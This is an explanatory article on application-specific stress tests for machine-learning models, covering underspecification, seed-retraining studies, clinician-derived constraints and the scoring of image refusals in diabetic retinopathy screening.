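# Application-specific stress tests for deployed machine-learning models

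## What a stress test checks that held-out accuracy does not

In machine learning, a stress test evaluates a model on inputs or subsets chosen to check a behaviour that its ordinary test does not. A radiology department might run a pneumonia classifier on images from a scanner that contributed no training data, or a carmaker might score a pedestrian detector on night footage alone. Software engineers have stress-tested programs for decades, as Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues note in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021). Machine-learning practitioners have traditionally relied on random held-out tests instead.

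### The random held-out set

A supervised model is a function f from an input x, say a chest X-ray, to a label y, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To build one, a developer collects examples with known labels, sets a random part of them aside, and fits f to the rest by making its average error small. The part set aside is the held-out set, and the share of it that f labels correctly is the held-out accuracy. In symbols, let P be the distribution behind the examples (the joint probability of each pair of input and label) and let ℓ be a penalty for wrong answers. Training tries to lower, and the held-out set estimates, the risk

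R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for pairs (X, Y) from P.

The held-out accuracy estimate is sound because the split is random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that two datasets come from the same distribution if their data-generating and sampling processes are both identical. Shuffling one collection before dividing it meets both conditions. With 10,000 held-out cases and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

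D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe held-out evaluation as giving a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from P. Because the figure is an aggregate, a model can give the wrong answer every time for a group that makes up 2% of patients while lowering overall accuracy by only two percentage points. The figure also applies only to P, so it has no bearing on a second hospital with its own distribution P′ unless someone can argue that P′ is close to P in the relevant respects. Collecting more held-out data reduces uncertainty about R(f, P) but not about R(f, P′).

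In radiology, 81% of published external validations found lower performance on new data, according to a review cited in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*. About a quarter found a drop of 0.10 or more in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The spine-care survey attributes this to models fitting the specifics of one site. That is plausible, but a new hospital may also have patients who are harder to diagnose.

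### Intended use and required behaviour

Whether P is the right distribution to care about depends on the model's intended use: who uses it, on whom, with what equipment and for which decision. A required behaviour is a property the model must have in that use, stated precisely enough for a test to show a violation. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contract, a term they take from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where average correctness is only one of many contracts a user might rely on.

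Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) give two examples of such lists in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. A hypothetical pharmacy chatbot must handle typos, drugs that do not exist and conversations of up to 12 turns, and it must refuse requests for prescription medicines. A hypothetical assistant for MRI reports must handle data from the four largest scanner vendors and may decline poor-quality images. Unlike "the model should be robust", each of these requirements can be turned into a few measurements.

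### What can change between training and use

A shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution changes, using the two factorizations P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical examples.

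In a covariate shift, the inputs P(X) change while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a label shift, the prevalence P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, because the disease looks the same in those who have it. A label shift can change the right response to a classifier's flag even though the classifier and the disease are unchanged. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, it flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of being sick. If only 10 of 1,000 are sick, it flags 9 sick patients and 99 healthy ones, and the chance falls to about one in twelve.

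Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), while P(X) stays constant. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

New imaging equipment can produce different pictures of the same disease, so that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) does not. Butler and colleagues treat this as a fourth type of shift, "anti-causal features shift", whereas the 2024 survey classes it as concept shift in problems where the label causes the input. Butler and colleagues also hold that in healthcare several components usually change together.

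A wrong diagnosis of why a model fails can lead to the wrong fix. In one invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. This looks like covariate shift, so the investigators apply the standard correction and give more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's. The correction barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. A tester who knows only that the inputs differ could likewise choose the wrong test. For example, a test on older patients would not have exposed the problem with the monitors.

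### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model can also fail because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not in deployment. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the label. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on data from the same source can distinguish these rules, and nothing in the data indicates that people intended the network to use shape.

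The general condition behind this is underspecification, which means that one training procedure can return many models with equal held-out accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere, just as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models whose risk on the training distribution P is near the best achievable. A procedure that selects models only by held-out performance returns an arbitrary member of F*, even if the set contains a model that would behave well everywhere. In their experiments, changing only the random seed was enough to produce a different member. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their procedure enforces.

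Underspecification differs from overfitting in that a held-out test, by definition, does not detect it. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples, which the test detects because the model does badly on the held-out set.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which held-out accuracy favours the wrong model. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around lesions they judge to be cancerous, and that judgement may rest on information missing from the photograph. A model that uses the ink will then score higher than one that ignores it, but the ink will be absent when the model is used to help make the diagnosis.

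### Three designs

D'Amour and colleagues set out three kinds of stress test, each able to refute a different sort of required behaviour.

A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set D′ by an attribute A, such as the camera or the patient's age band, into subsets D′(a) = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}. The tester computes a metric on each subset, such as accuracy or calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies), and compares the results. This can show that a claim like "the model performs about equally well in every age band" is false. It can't detect differences across an attribute that nobody recorded, or in a group too small to measure.

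A shifted evaluation computes the average metric on a test set drawn from a new distribution P′ ≠ P. One way to get P′ is to apply a transformation T, such as blurring, to every input and keep the labels, so that P′ is the distribution of (T(X), Y). Another is to collect new data with a different instrument or protocol. The evaluation checks behaviour such as "average accuracy stays above 90% on the new camera". Because the result is still an average, new successes in some cases can offset new errors in others.

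Contrastive evaluations work on single examples. The tester turns each base input xᵢ into a matched set zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …), whose members differ in one controlled respect, and measures how much the model's outputs disagree within the set. The tester can use this to refute a claim such as "the prediction does not depend on the time of day of the blood test". If the changes preserve the correct label, the tester does not need to know the label, because two different answers cannot both be right. But passing does not show that the model is accurate, since a model that calls everyone healthy would show no disagreement.

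Researchers define stress testing differently. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, state that there is no consensus on what it includes, and adopt these three designs. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) defines stress tests as examples from different distributions, which fits the shifted design best. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) describes stress testing as identifying, modelling and simulating challenging scenarios. Regulation does not settle the definition either, because the leading AI frameworks, including the EU AI Act, lack the detail to guide testing in a particular domain, according to Xian and colleagues. A developer's claim that a model "passed stress testing" therefore means little unless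 the developer lists the tests.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease that half the patients in its data have. Many of the images contain a marker, perhaps a tag from the ward where staff took the picture. The marker's presence matches the disease label 95% of the time in this hospital but only 50% of the time elsewhere, where it therefore carries no information about the disease. Model A uses signs of the disease itself and is right 95% of the time everywhere, whatever the marker shows, while Model B uses only the marker.

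| Evaluation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the held-out set | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on held-out cases where marker and label disagree | 95% | 0% |
| Accuracy with the marker assigned by coin toss | 95% | 50% |
| Predictions that change when the marker is switched | 0% | 100% |

Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two models, no matter how many cases the hospital adds. No rule that combines the two signals beats 95% either, because the choice is obvious when they agree, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the marker agreed with the label 99% of the time, B would score four points higher on the ordinary test, and the example would become a structural failure.

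The shifted test assigns the marker by coin toss, which makes it independent of the label. A hundred images are plenty to tell 95% accuracy from 50%. The contrastive test switches the marker on each image and compares the two predictions, so it needs no labels.

Stratifying the held-out set exposes B's flaw only if the images are split by both marker and label. Splitting by either one alone reveals nothing, because B scores 95% in each group. But B is always wrong in the 5% of cases where marker and label conflict, which is about 50 images in a held-out set of 1,000. The hospital could therefore have found the flaw in its own data by recording which images had the marker and comparing that with the labels.

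### Choosing the tests

All of those tests require someone to already suspect the marker. Many other features of an image could have the same effect, and a deployment can differ from the training hospital in many ways. Just ten yes-or-no conditions combine into 1,024 distinct situations, and testing each with 100 labelled images would take more than 100,000 images. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of the possible failures "a major challenge" that requires domain knowledge. They also found that results on one stress test are often weak predictors of results on another, so passing a convenient test is a weak reason to skip one that is harder to run.

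Convenient tests can also mislead about the shift they are meant to simulate. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. They checked which synthetic tests would have predicted the change in performance. Among the simple image edits, changing the sharpness predicted it best, but the correlation with the real change was only r = 0.30. The correlation was r = 0.93 for images from a generative model that redrew each patient's X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it.

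The contrast probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, and pooling the two helps any method that gets the direction right. Agreement on the ranking of results was lower, at 0.49, against 0.13 for the sharpness edit. Stammel and colleagues also ran each edit at a single strength and concede that the right strength is hard to choose. Their method underestimated some of the losses in mammography. The generator also had to learn from images taken on the target scanner, so it could only test for a shift that someone had already identified.

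Developers often test much less than this. Of more than 50 biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined, about 31% had no robustness assessment. For a third, the evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, though how those datasets relate to one another is generally unknown; 9.8% were tested on data from an external site and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. Xian and colleagues propose that developers rank the plausible ways a model could degrade in its intended use and test the most important first. This is a sensible use of limited resources, but it misses any problems the developers don't think of.

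Even a test on shifted data estimates how often a model errs against some reference distribution. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that this habit discourages developers from looking for rare, severe corner cases. The checks a model needs also change, because, as D'Amour and Heller note, both the requirements and the world in which people use the model keep changing. Testers must choose a few checks from an endless supply, with a finite budget and before the harm is known, and nobody may have thought to test for the failure that matters most.

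## Google's 2020 study of identically trained models

One way to decide which checks to prioritize is to train the same model several times and see where the copies' results differ. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, a Google-led group of 40 researchers, did this with models for image recognition, eye and skin disease, language, kidney injury and genetic risk. Those models are now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure works for any pipeline that someone has the resources to run more than once.

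The study's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of an outbreak, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow like exp((β − 1/D)t). Case counts from the first weeks therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D individually. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, including any early days held out as a test. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once under the first setting and about 36% under the second. A fitting routine could return either setting, depending on its initial guess. The same can happen when training a neural network, which has millions of parameters and starts from a random initial guess.

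### The retraining protocol

The protocol has four steps:

1. Keep the data and the training procedure fixed, and train several copies that differ only in one arbitrary choice. This is usually the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.
2. Score every copy on the held-out set and confirm that the scores are practically equal.
3. Run the same stress tests on every copy.
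4. Check whether the spread in the stress-test results is large, unpredictable from held-out accuracy, and systematic.

To judge whether the spread on a stress test is large, D'Amour and colleagues compare it with the spread on the held-out set or with an outside reference, such as the gap between two different architectures. To judge whether it is unpredictable, they calculate the rank correlation between the copies' held-out accuracy and their performance on the stress test. This equals 1 if the copies rank in the same order on both and is near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A high value would suggest that the copies were never equivalent, and the developer could fix the problem by shipping the one with the best held-out score. A spread is systematic if it reflects differences in what the copies do rather than which cases happened to be in a small test set.

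In step 2, the lack of a statistically significant difference is poor evidence of equality, because hardly any difference is significant with three noisy runs. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends declaring in advance the largest difference that will count as none, then running an equivalence test against that margin. It also suggests at least five seeds on small and medium benchmarks and at least three where training is expensive. Five copies can expose a large spread, but they are too few for the rank correlation, because two unrelated orderings of five copies have a correlation of 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time.

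### Photographs, retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies had an accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. The stress tests came from ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as motion blur to the same test photographs. Under strong pixelation, accuracy averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on clean images. Under brightness changes, the spread was only about 0.3 points.

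More pre-training data did not remove the effect. D'Amour and Heller report that a larger model pre-trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the seed for fine-tuning, the final training stage, varied.

In the retinal experiment, which is closer to a real deployment decision, ten models graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and all were trained on photographs from four camera types. On photographs from a fifth type, AUC varied more among the models than on the ordinary test.

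But the new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, and a smaller test set widens the spread by itself. Suppose two copies disagree on 10% of images and each is right in half of those cases. The gap between their measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/n), which is about 0.5 points for 3,712 images and 1.9 points for 287. The spread would nearly quadruple even if the new camera had no effect on the models. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether the spread was larger than the sample sizes would explain. They obtained z = 2.47, and chance alone produces a value that high less than 1% of the time.

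They also compared the calibration curves of two copies. The curves were nearly identical on each familiar camera type but clearly different on the new one. If a clinic referred every patient above some predicted risk, the number of referrals after a change of camera would depend on the seed.

The skin experiment gave weaker evidence. Ten models identified common skin conditions from photographs, and the researchers split the results by estimated skin type. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within some skin types varied more. Some of that extra variation was no larger than sampling noise would produce in groups of that size. D'Amour and Heller also note that trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs and may have mislabelled some. A developer who found this pattern should collect more images of the affected skin types before drawing conclusions about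 the model.

### Kidney injury, language and genes

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict it up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent neural network. Hospital records include measurements of the patient, but they also reflect how the hospital works, such as when a nurse drew blood and which other tests the doctor ordered at the same time. The timing and choice of tests can help predict illness, since worried doctors order more tests, but they may not be predictive in a hospital with different routines.

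The stress test changed the time of day and the laboratory orders in each record but not the patient's physiology. Two copies of the model that differed only in random seed changed their decisions at different rates, and mostly for different patients. The small overlap is less informative than the difference in rates, because any disturbance easily flips decisions for patients near the decision threshold, and the two copies will place somewhat different patients there.

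In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The researchers pre-trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times, producing 100 models with similar accuracy on ordinary tests. Their stress tests included sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", for instance, does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", and a model that relies on shared words will get this wrong. The 100 models differed widely on such tests. In related language tasks, the random seed also changed how strongly a model associated occupations with gender.

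The genetic study shows that the problem also occurs in models that are not neural networks. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, in this case to predict pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several variants in each cluster predict almost equally well, and the choice among them is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues made that choice at random 1,000 times, fitted a score to British participants each time, and applied the scores to non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Variants that are usually inherited together in one population may be inherited together less often in another, and researchers cannot tell from British data which variant in a cluster will keep its predictive value.

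### One stress test cannot stand in for another

Most correlations between stress tests were weak, even between tests that corrupted the same photographs in different ways. A developer who trains ten copies of a model and ships the one that handles blur best therefore learns little about how it handles poor contrast, and can't reliably predict how it will handle photographs from a new camera.

These results do not prove that different kinds of robustness are unrelated. The models in each comparison came from nearly the same pipeline and had nearly the same held-out accuracy, and correlations shrink when the things being compared hardly differ. If copies barely vary on a test, their ranking on it is mostly noise. If two architectures are quite different, one may well be better on almost every corruption. The results apply most directly to a developer choosing among copies of one model, who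 has to run each test that matters for the intended use.

### Ranking candidate tests by disagreement

The same experiment can help to decide which tests to run first. Where retrained copies disagree, training has left the behaviour undetermined, and nobody can rely on the next training run to get it right. For m copies f₁, …, fₘ and a candidate test t with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a simple measure is the average disagreement between pairs:

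D(t) = [2 / (m(m − 1))] · Σ_{j<k} (share of inputs xᵢ for which fⱼ(xᵢ) ≠ fₖ(xᵢ)).

The tester computes D for every candidate test and starts with those where D rises most above its value on the held-out set. This needs no labels, which are usually the expensive part in medicine. Most of the compute goes to training the copies, and the amount is modest when only the fine-tuning stage has to be repeated.

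In the earlier hospital example, suppose some seeds produce Model A, which uses signs of the disease, and others produce Model B, which uses the marker. If each model is 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of held-out images. When a coin toss assigns the marker, they disagree on 50%. A change of image size that affected neither model would leave the figure at 9.5%. The tester could therefore see that the marker deserves attention before a radiologist had labelled any new images.

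Researchers have long used disagreement in this way for other purposes. In query-by-committee, which dates from the early 1990s, a learning system requests labels for the examples on which its candidate models differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) applies related reasoning to stress tests and formalises the smallest test that can decide between two candidate models. It also cites evidence that disagreement between training runs predicts test error. D therefore needs careful interpretation, because copies can disagree when the inputs are hard for every model, as with photographs too blurred for anyone to recognise. A high D should move a test up the list only if the condition could occur in use and a mistake there would do harm.

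### Seeds in language models

Later work on other models has found that how much the random seed matters depends on the stage of training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, 45 runs in all. Training was generally highly consistent across seeds, but two of the nine new runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in training error. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) confirms that these two ended up much further from the other runs than those were from one another. The two runs are poor examples of underspecification, however, because they were also outliers in ordinary performance and a standard evaluation would have caught them.

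Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely copies agree about the next token, a word or piece of a word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), which is zero when two models' probabilities, p(w) and q(w), are equal for every token w. Copies began with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and finally converged again slowly. Larger models converged again faster, while the smaller ones never did. Copies also converged more reliably on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. This is a disadvantage for medical or legal applications, where the terms that matter most are often rare.

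A model with 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and agreement on ordinary text is closer to a held-out result than to a stress test, so these findings don't establish that scale removes the problem. Few developers could afford to pre-train a frontier model ten times to find out. They can vary the fine-tuning seed, but that doesn't show how behaviour already fixed by pre-training would differ between pre-training runs.

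Fine-tuning seeds still matter. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five fine-tuning runs on each of several language benchmarks. On one where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4% with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, yet any two runs gave different answers to about 21% of the questions. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and two runs still differed on 5% of answers. Because runs with similar scores can make many different mistakes, D counts disagreements on individual inputs rather than the gap between average scores.

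The seed can even determine whether a training method appears to work. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. When the model trained on whichever answer it gave most often, accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The first run had used more test problems, but it still showed a gain and the others losses when all three were scored on the same 175. With another method, STaR, accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 6.9 points with all three seeds. Three seeds are too few to estimate the average effect of either method, but they show that one successful run of the first method is weak evidence that it works.

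Variation between random seeds also affects claims that one medical model is better than another. If two copies of the same model trained with different seeds can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different models may also come from the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to the uncertainty in such comparisons and uses simulation to show that this raises the amount of evidence needed.

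### A shortcut that every copy shares

Disagreement between identically trained models shows only where training did not determine their behavior. If every copy learns the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answers, and ranking the tests by disagreement will put the one that would expose the shortcut near the bottom.

If the marker in the hospital example agreed with the label 99% of the time, every seed might produce Model B. The copies would then give identical answers both on the held-out set and after the coin toss, so D would be zero in both cases even though accuracy fell from 99% to 50%. Comparing retrained copies therefore does not detect this kind of failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural.

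The study also tested the 50 ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies averaged only about 26%, but their accuracies differed by just a few tenths of a point. A tester who looked only at the spread would have given ObjectNet a low priority, although every copy performed badly.

Changing the seed may also produce too narrow a range of models. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, observe that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, so they train the models to differ. For each image, they compute each model's input gradient, ∇f(x), the direction in which a small change to the image would alter the output most. During training, they add a penalty equal to cos² of the angle between two models' gradients. The penalty is largest when both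 models respond most to the same change and zero when the gradients are at right angles.

Two models could satisfy this penalty alone by responding to different pixel patterns that never occur in photographs, and still give the same answer to every real image. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the ways natural images vary. The resulting models used predictive features that ordinarily trained models had not used. In one example, three models gave the same answer to a question about a photograph while relying on different parts of it, so models with the same outputs can still differ in ways worth testing.

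This widens the search, but someone must still use domain knowledge or data from the new setting to decide which feature is the right one. The method also searches for models with low error on the original data, so it may miss the better model if avoiding a shortcut greatly reduces accuracy on that data.

### Asking clinicians what the model must do

Expert knowledge can expose a fault that all the copies share, because it does not depend on the copies disagreeing. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried this with models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Their data covered 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, with 23 features for each.

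The researchers surveyed five clinicians on how the chance of survival should change when one feature rises and everything else stays the same. From the majority answers and further discussion, they drew nine required behaviours. For example, predicted survival should never rise with age, tumour stage or the level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. To test how the model responded to tumour stage, they set all 17,087 test patients to the same stage, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for every other stage. The average should never rise as the stage becomes more advanced.

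Some of the curves did rise for an ordinary model built from decision trees, even though it was trained on more than 68,000 patients. They rose in ranges with plentiful data as well as in ranges with sparse data. Vallon and colleagues then trained a second model under constraints that ruled out such increases. Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the ordinary test, so the constraints did not measurably reduce performance there, but there was also no reason to prefer the constrained model based on that test.

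To vary the degree of underspecification, the researchers trained the constrained and unconstrained versions on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained version performed better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed equally well with larger samples. The gap between their predictions shrank as the samples grew, but levelled off above zero. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' experience reduced performance, which is some evidence that the clinicians were right and that the data did not fit every set of constraints equally well.

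The design differs from the 2020 protocol in ways that limit what researchers can learn from it about underspecification. Each comparison pairs a constrained model with an unconstrained one, so it does not measure how much unconstrained copies disagree among themselves. Small training samples also add statistical noise, which Vallon and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gap. The test can also miss violations, because each curve is an average and can fall steadily while the prediction for some patients rises. A stricter test would change the tumour stage for one patient at a time and count the violations.

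In another experiment, six clinicians compared the two versions on 216 patients. For each patient, one clinician saw two charts of the features that had most influenced the predictions and chose the better chart, without knowing how the models differed. The odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the explanations (p = 0.031). Because only one clinician judged each patient, the experiment could not measure how often experts would disagree. The result does suggest that clinicians' time could be used efficiently by asking them about the patients on whom two equally accurate models differ most.

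## Image corruptions for eye screening in clinics

Clinicians can say how a prediction should respond to age or tumour stage, but other required behaviours depend on the room where people use the model, and a developer may notice them only by going there. Google found several such behaviours when it took a model that screens for diabetic retinopathy to clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early.

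### Refused photographs in Thailand

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result can take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

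Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a quality threshold. MIT Technology Review reported that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. Clinics also had to upload the images to a remote server, and one nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours. When the system worked, it helped a good deal,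 and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

The refusals had a medical reason, since blur or a dark area can hide the part of the eye that matters for the diagnosis. But as Beede (2020) points out in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, clinicians also disagree about which images are readable, depending on their equipment and experience. Google changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed refused images alongside the patient's records, instead of referring every patient automatically. This spares patients unnecessary trips but takes up the time of eye specialists, who are in short supply in Thailand.

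Google's earlier validation could not have predicted the refusal rate because it used only gradable photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 of them from the Thai national programme. Other studies have also excluded ungradable images. In Spain, *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) started with 7,454 images and kept the 7,195 that staff considered gradable. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), which tested a handheld camera, went from 6,404 patients to 5,752 after dropping ungradable and unlabelled images. These exclusions make sense for testing whether a model recognises disease in a clear photograph, but a clinic also needs to know how many of its own photographs will be clear enough.

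Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later used the system on 7,651 Thai patients at nine primary care sites, with retina specialists checking each image as a safeguard. The system remained accurate in these clinics. It detected 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists (p = 0.024), and the two were about equally good at clearing patients without it. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, whether for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retinal Physician's review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a rejection rate of between 8% and 39% for images in this study. It remained unclear whether faster results made patients healthier. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called benefits such as better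 attendance at referral appointments "implied but unproven".

### How to score a refusal

Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 of them have disease that needs referral. The model rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom are sick. Among the other 800, it flags 76 of the 80 sick patients and clears 684 of the 720 healthy ones. The clinic refers every patient whom the model flags or whose photographs it rejects. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative.

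| Measure | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 800 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 96% |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% |
| Patients referred | 112 | 312 |
| Share of referred patients who are sick | 68% | 31% |

The model would look excellent in a paper that reported only the first column. In the clinic, nearly two thirds of the referrals would come from refusals, and 180 of those 200 patients would have healthy eyes. According to *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), England's national screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 80% specificity. The model would meet that standard in the first column but not the second.

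The second column has a weakness too, because refusals raise sensitivity, and a model that refused everyone would score 100%. The 96% also assumes that every refused patient attends the appointment. If half of them stay home and everyone the model flags attends, the clinic finds 86 of the 100 sick patients. If 40 of the refused patients are sick rather than 20, it finds only 77. The refused group could plausibly include more sick patients, because cataracts cloud photographs and are more common in older people, who may have had diabetes for longer.

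Refusal rates per image and per patient can also differ. If a clinic photographs both eyes and refers the patient when either image fails, a 20% refusal rate per image means referring 20% of patients if both images always fail together, and 36% if they fail independently.

*Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* (2019) uses a better scheme, in which "ungradable" is a third possible answer alongside "refer" and "do not refer". Refusing a readable photograph or grading an unreadable one then counts as an error. Developers who use this scheme should still publish the refusal rate for each clinic, because it determines how many people have to travel.

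### Commercial systems on routine photographs

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) ran every photograph through seven systems from five companies, regardless of image quality. One of the systems had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The 311,604 images came from 23,724 veterans screened at Veterans Affairs sites in Puget Sound and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The study compared the systems' answers with the original human grades and with a set that experts had regraded.

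According to Retinal Physician's summary of the results, sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90%, and most systems did no better than the human graders. One system detected only 74.42% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The publication did not identify the systems, so a hospital could not use it to choose one.

Performance also differed between the two sites. In Retina Today, the researchers suggested that differences in imaging protocols, disease prevalence and patient demographics might explain this. The study could not separate their effects because all three changed together. The result is strong evidence that buyers should test a system on local images, but it gives developers little idea of what to fix.

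Rudnicka and colleagues did name the systems in their more recent comparison in London. Eight of the 25 vendors they invited took part, so vendors with doubts about their product could decline. The eight systems processed photographs from 201,438 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. Staff used drops to widen the patients' pupils, which made conditions easier than in Thailand in that respect. The systems flagged between 83.7% and 98.7% of visits with disease that needed referral, and at least 95.8% of those with proliferative disease. They also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy.

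In this study a positive result could mean disease, an image the software could not assess, or a technical failure, so some of the false alarms may be refusals. These would burden patients less than the refusals in Thailand did, because the plan in England is to send positive cases to a human grader, who looks at the same photographs before anyone has to travel.

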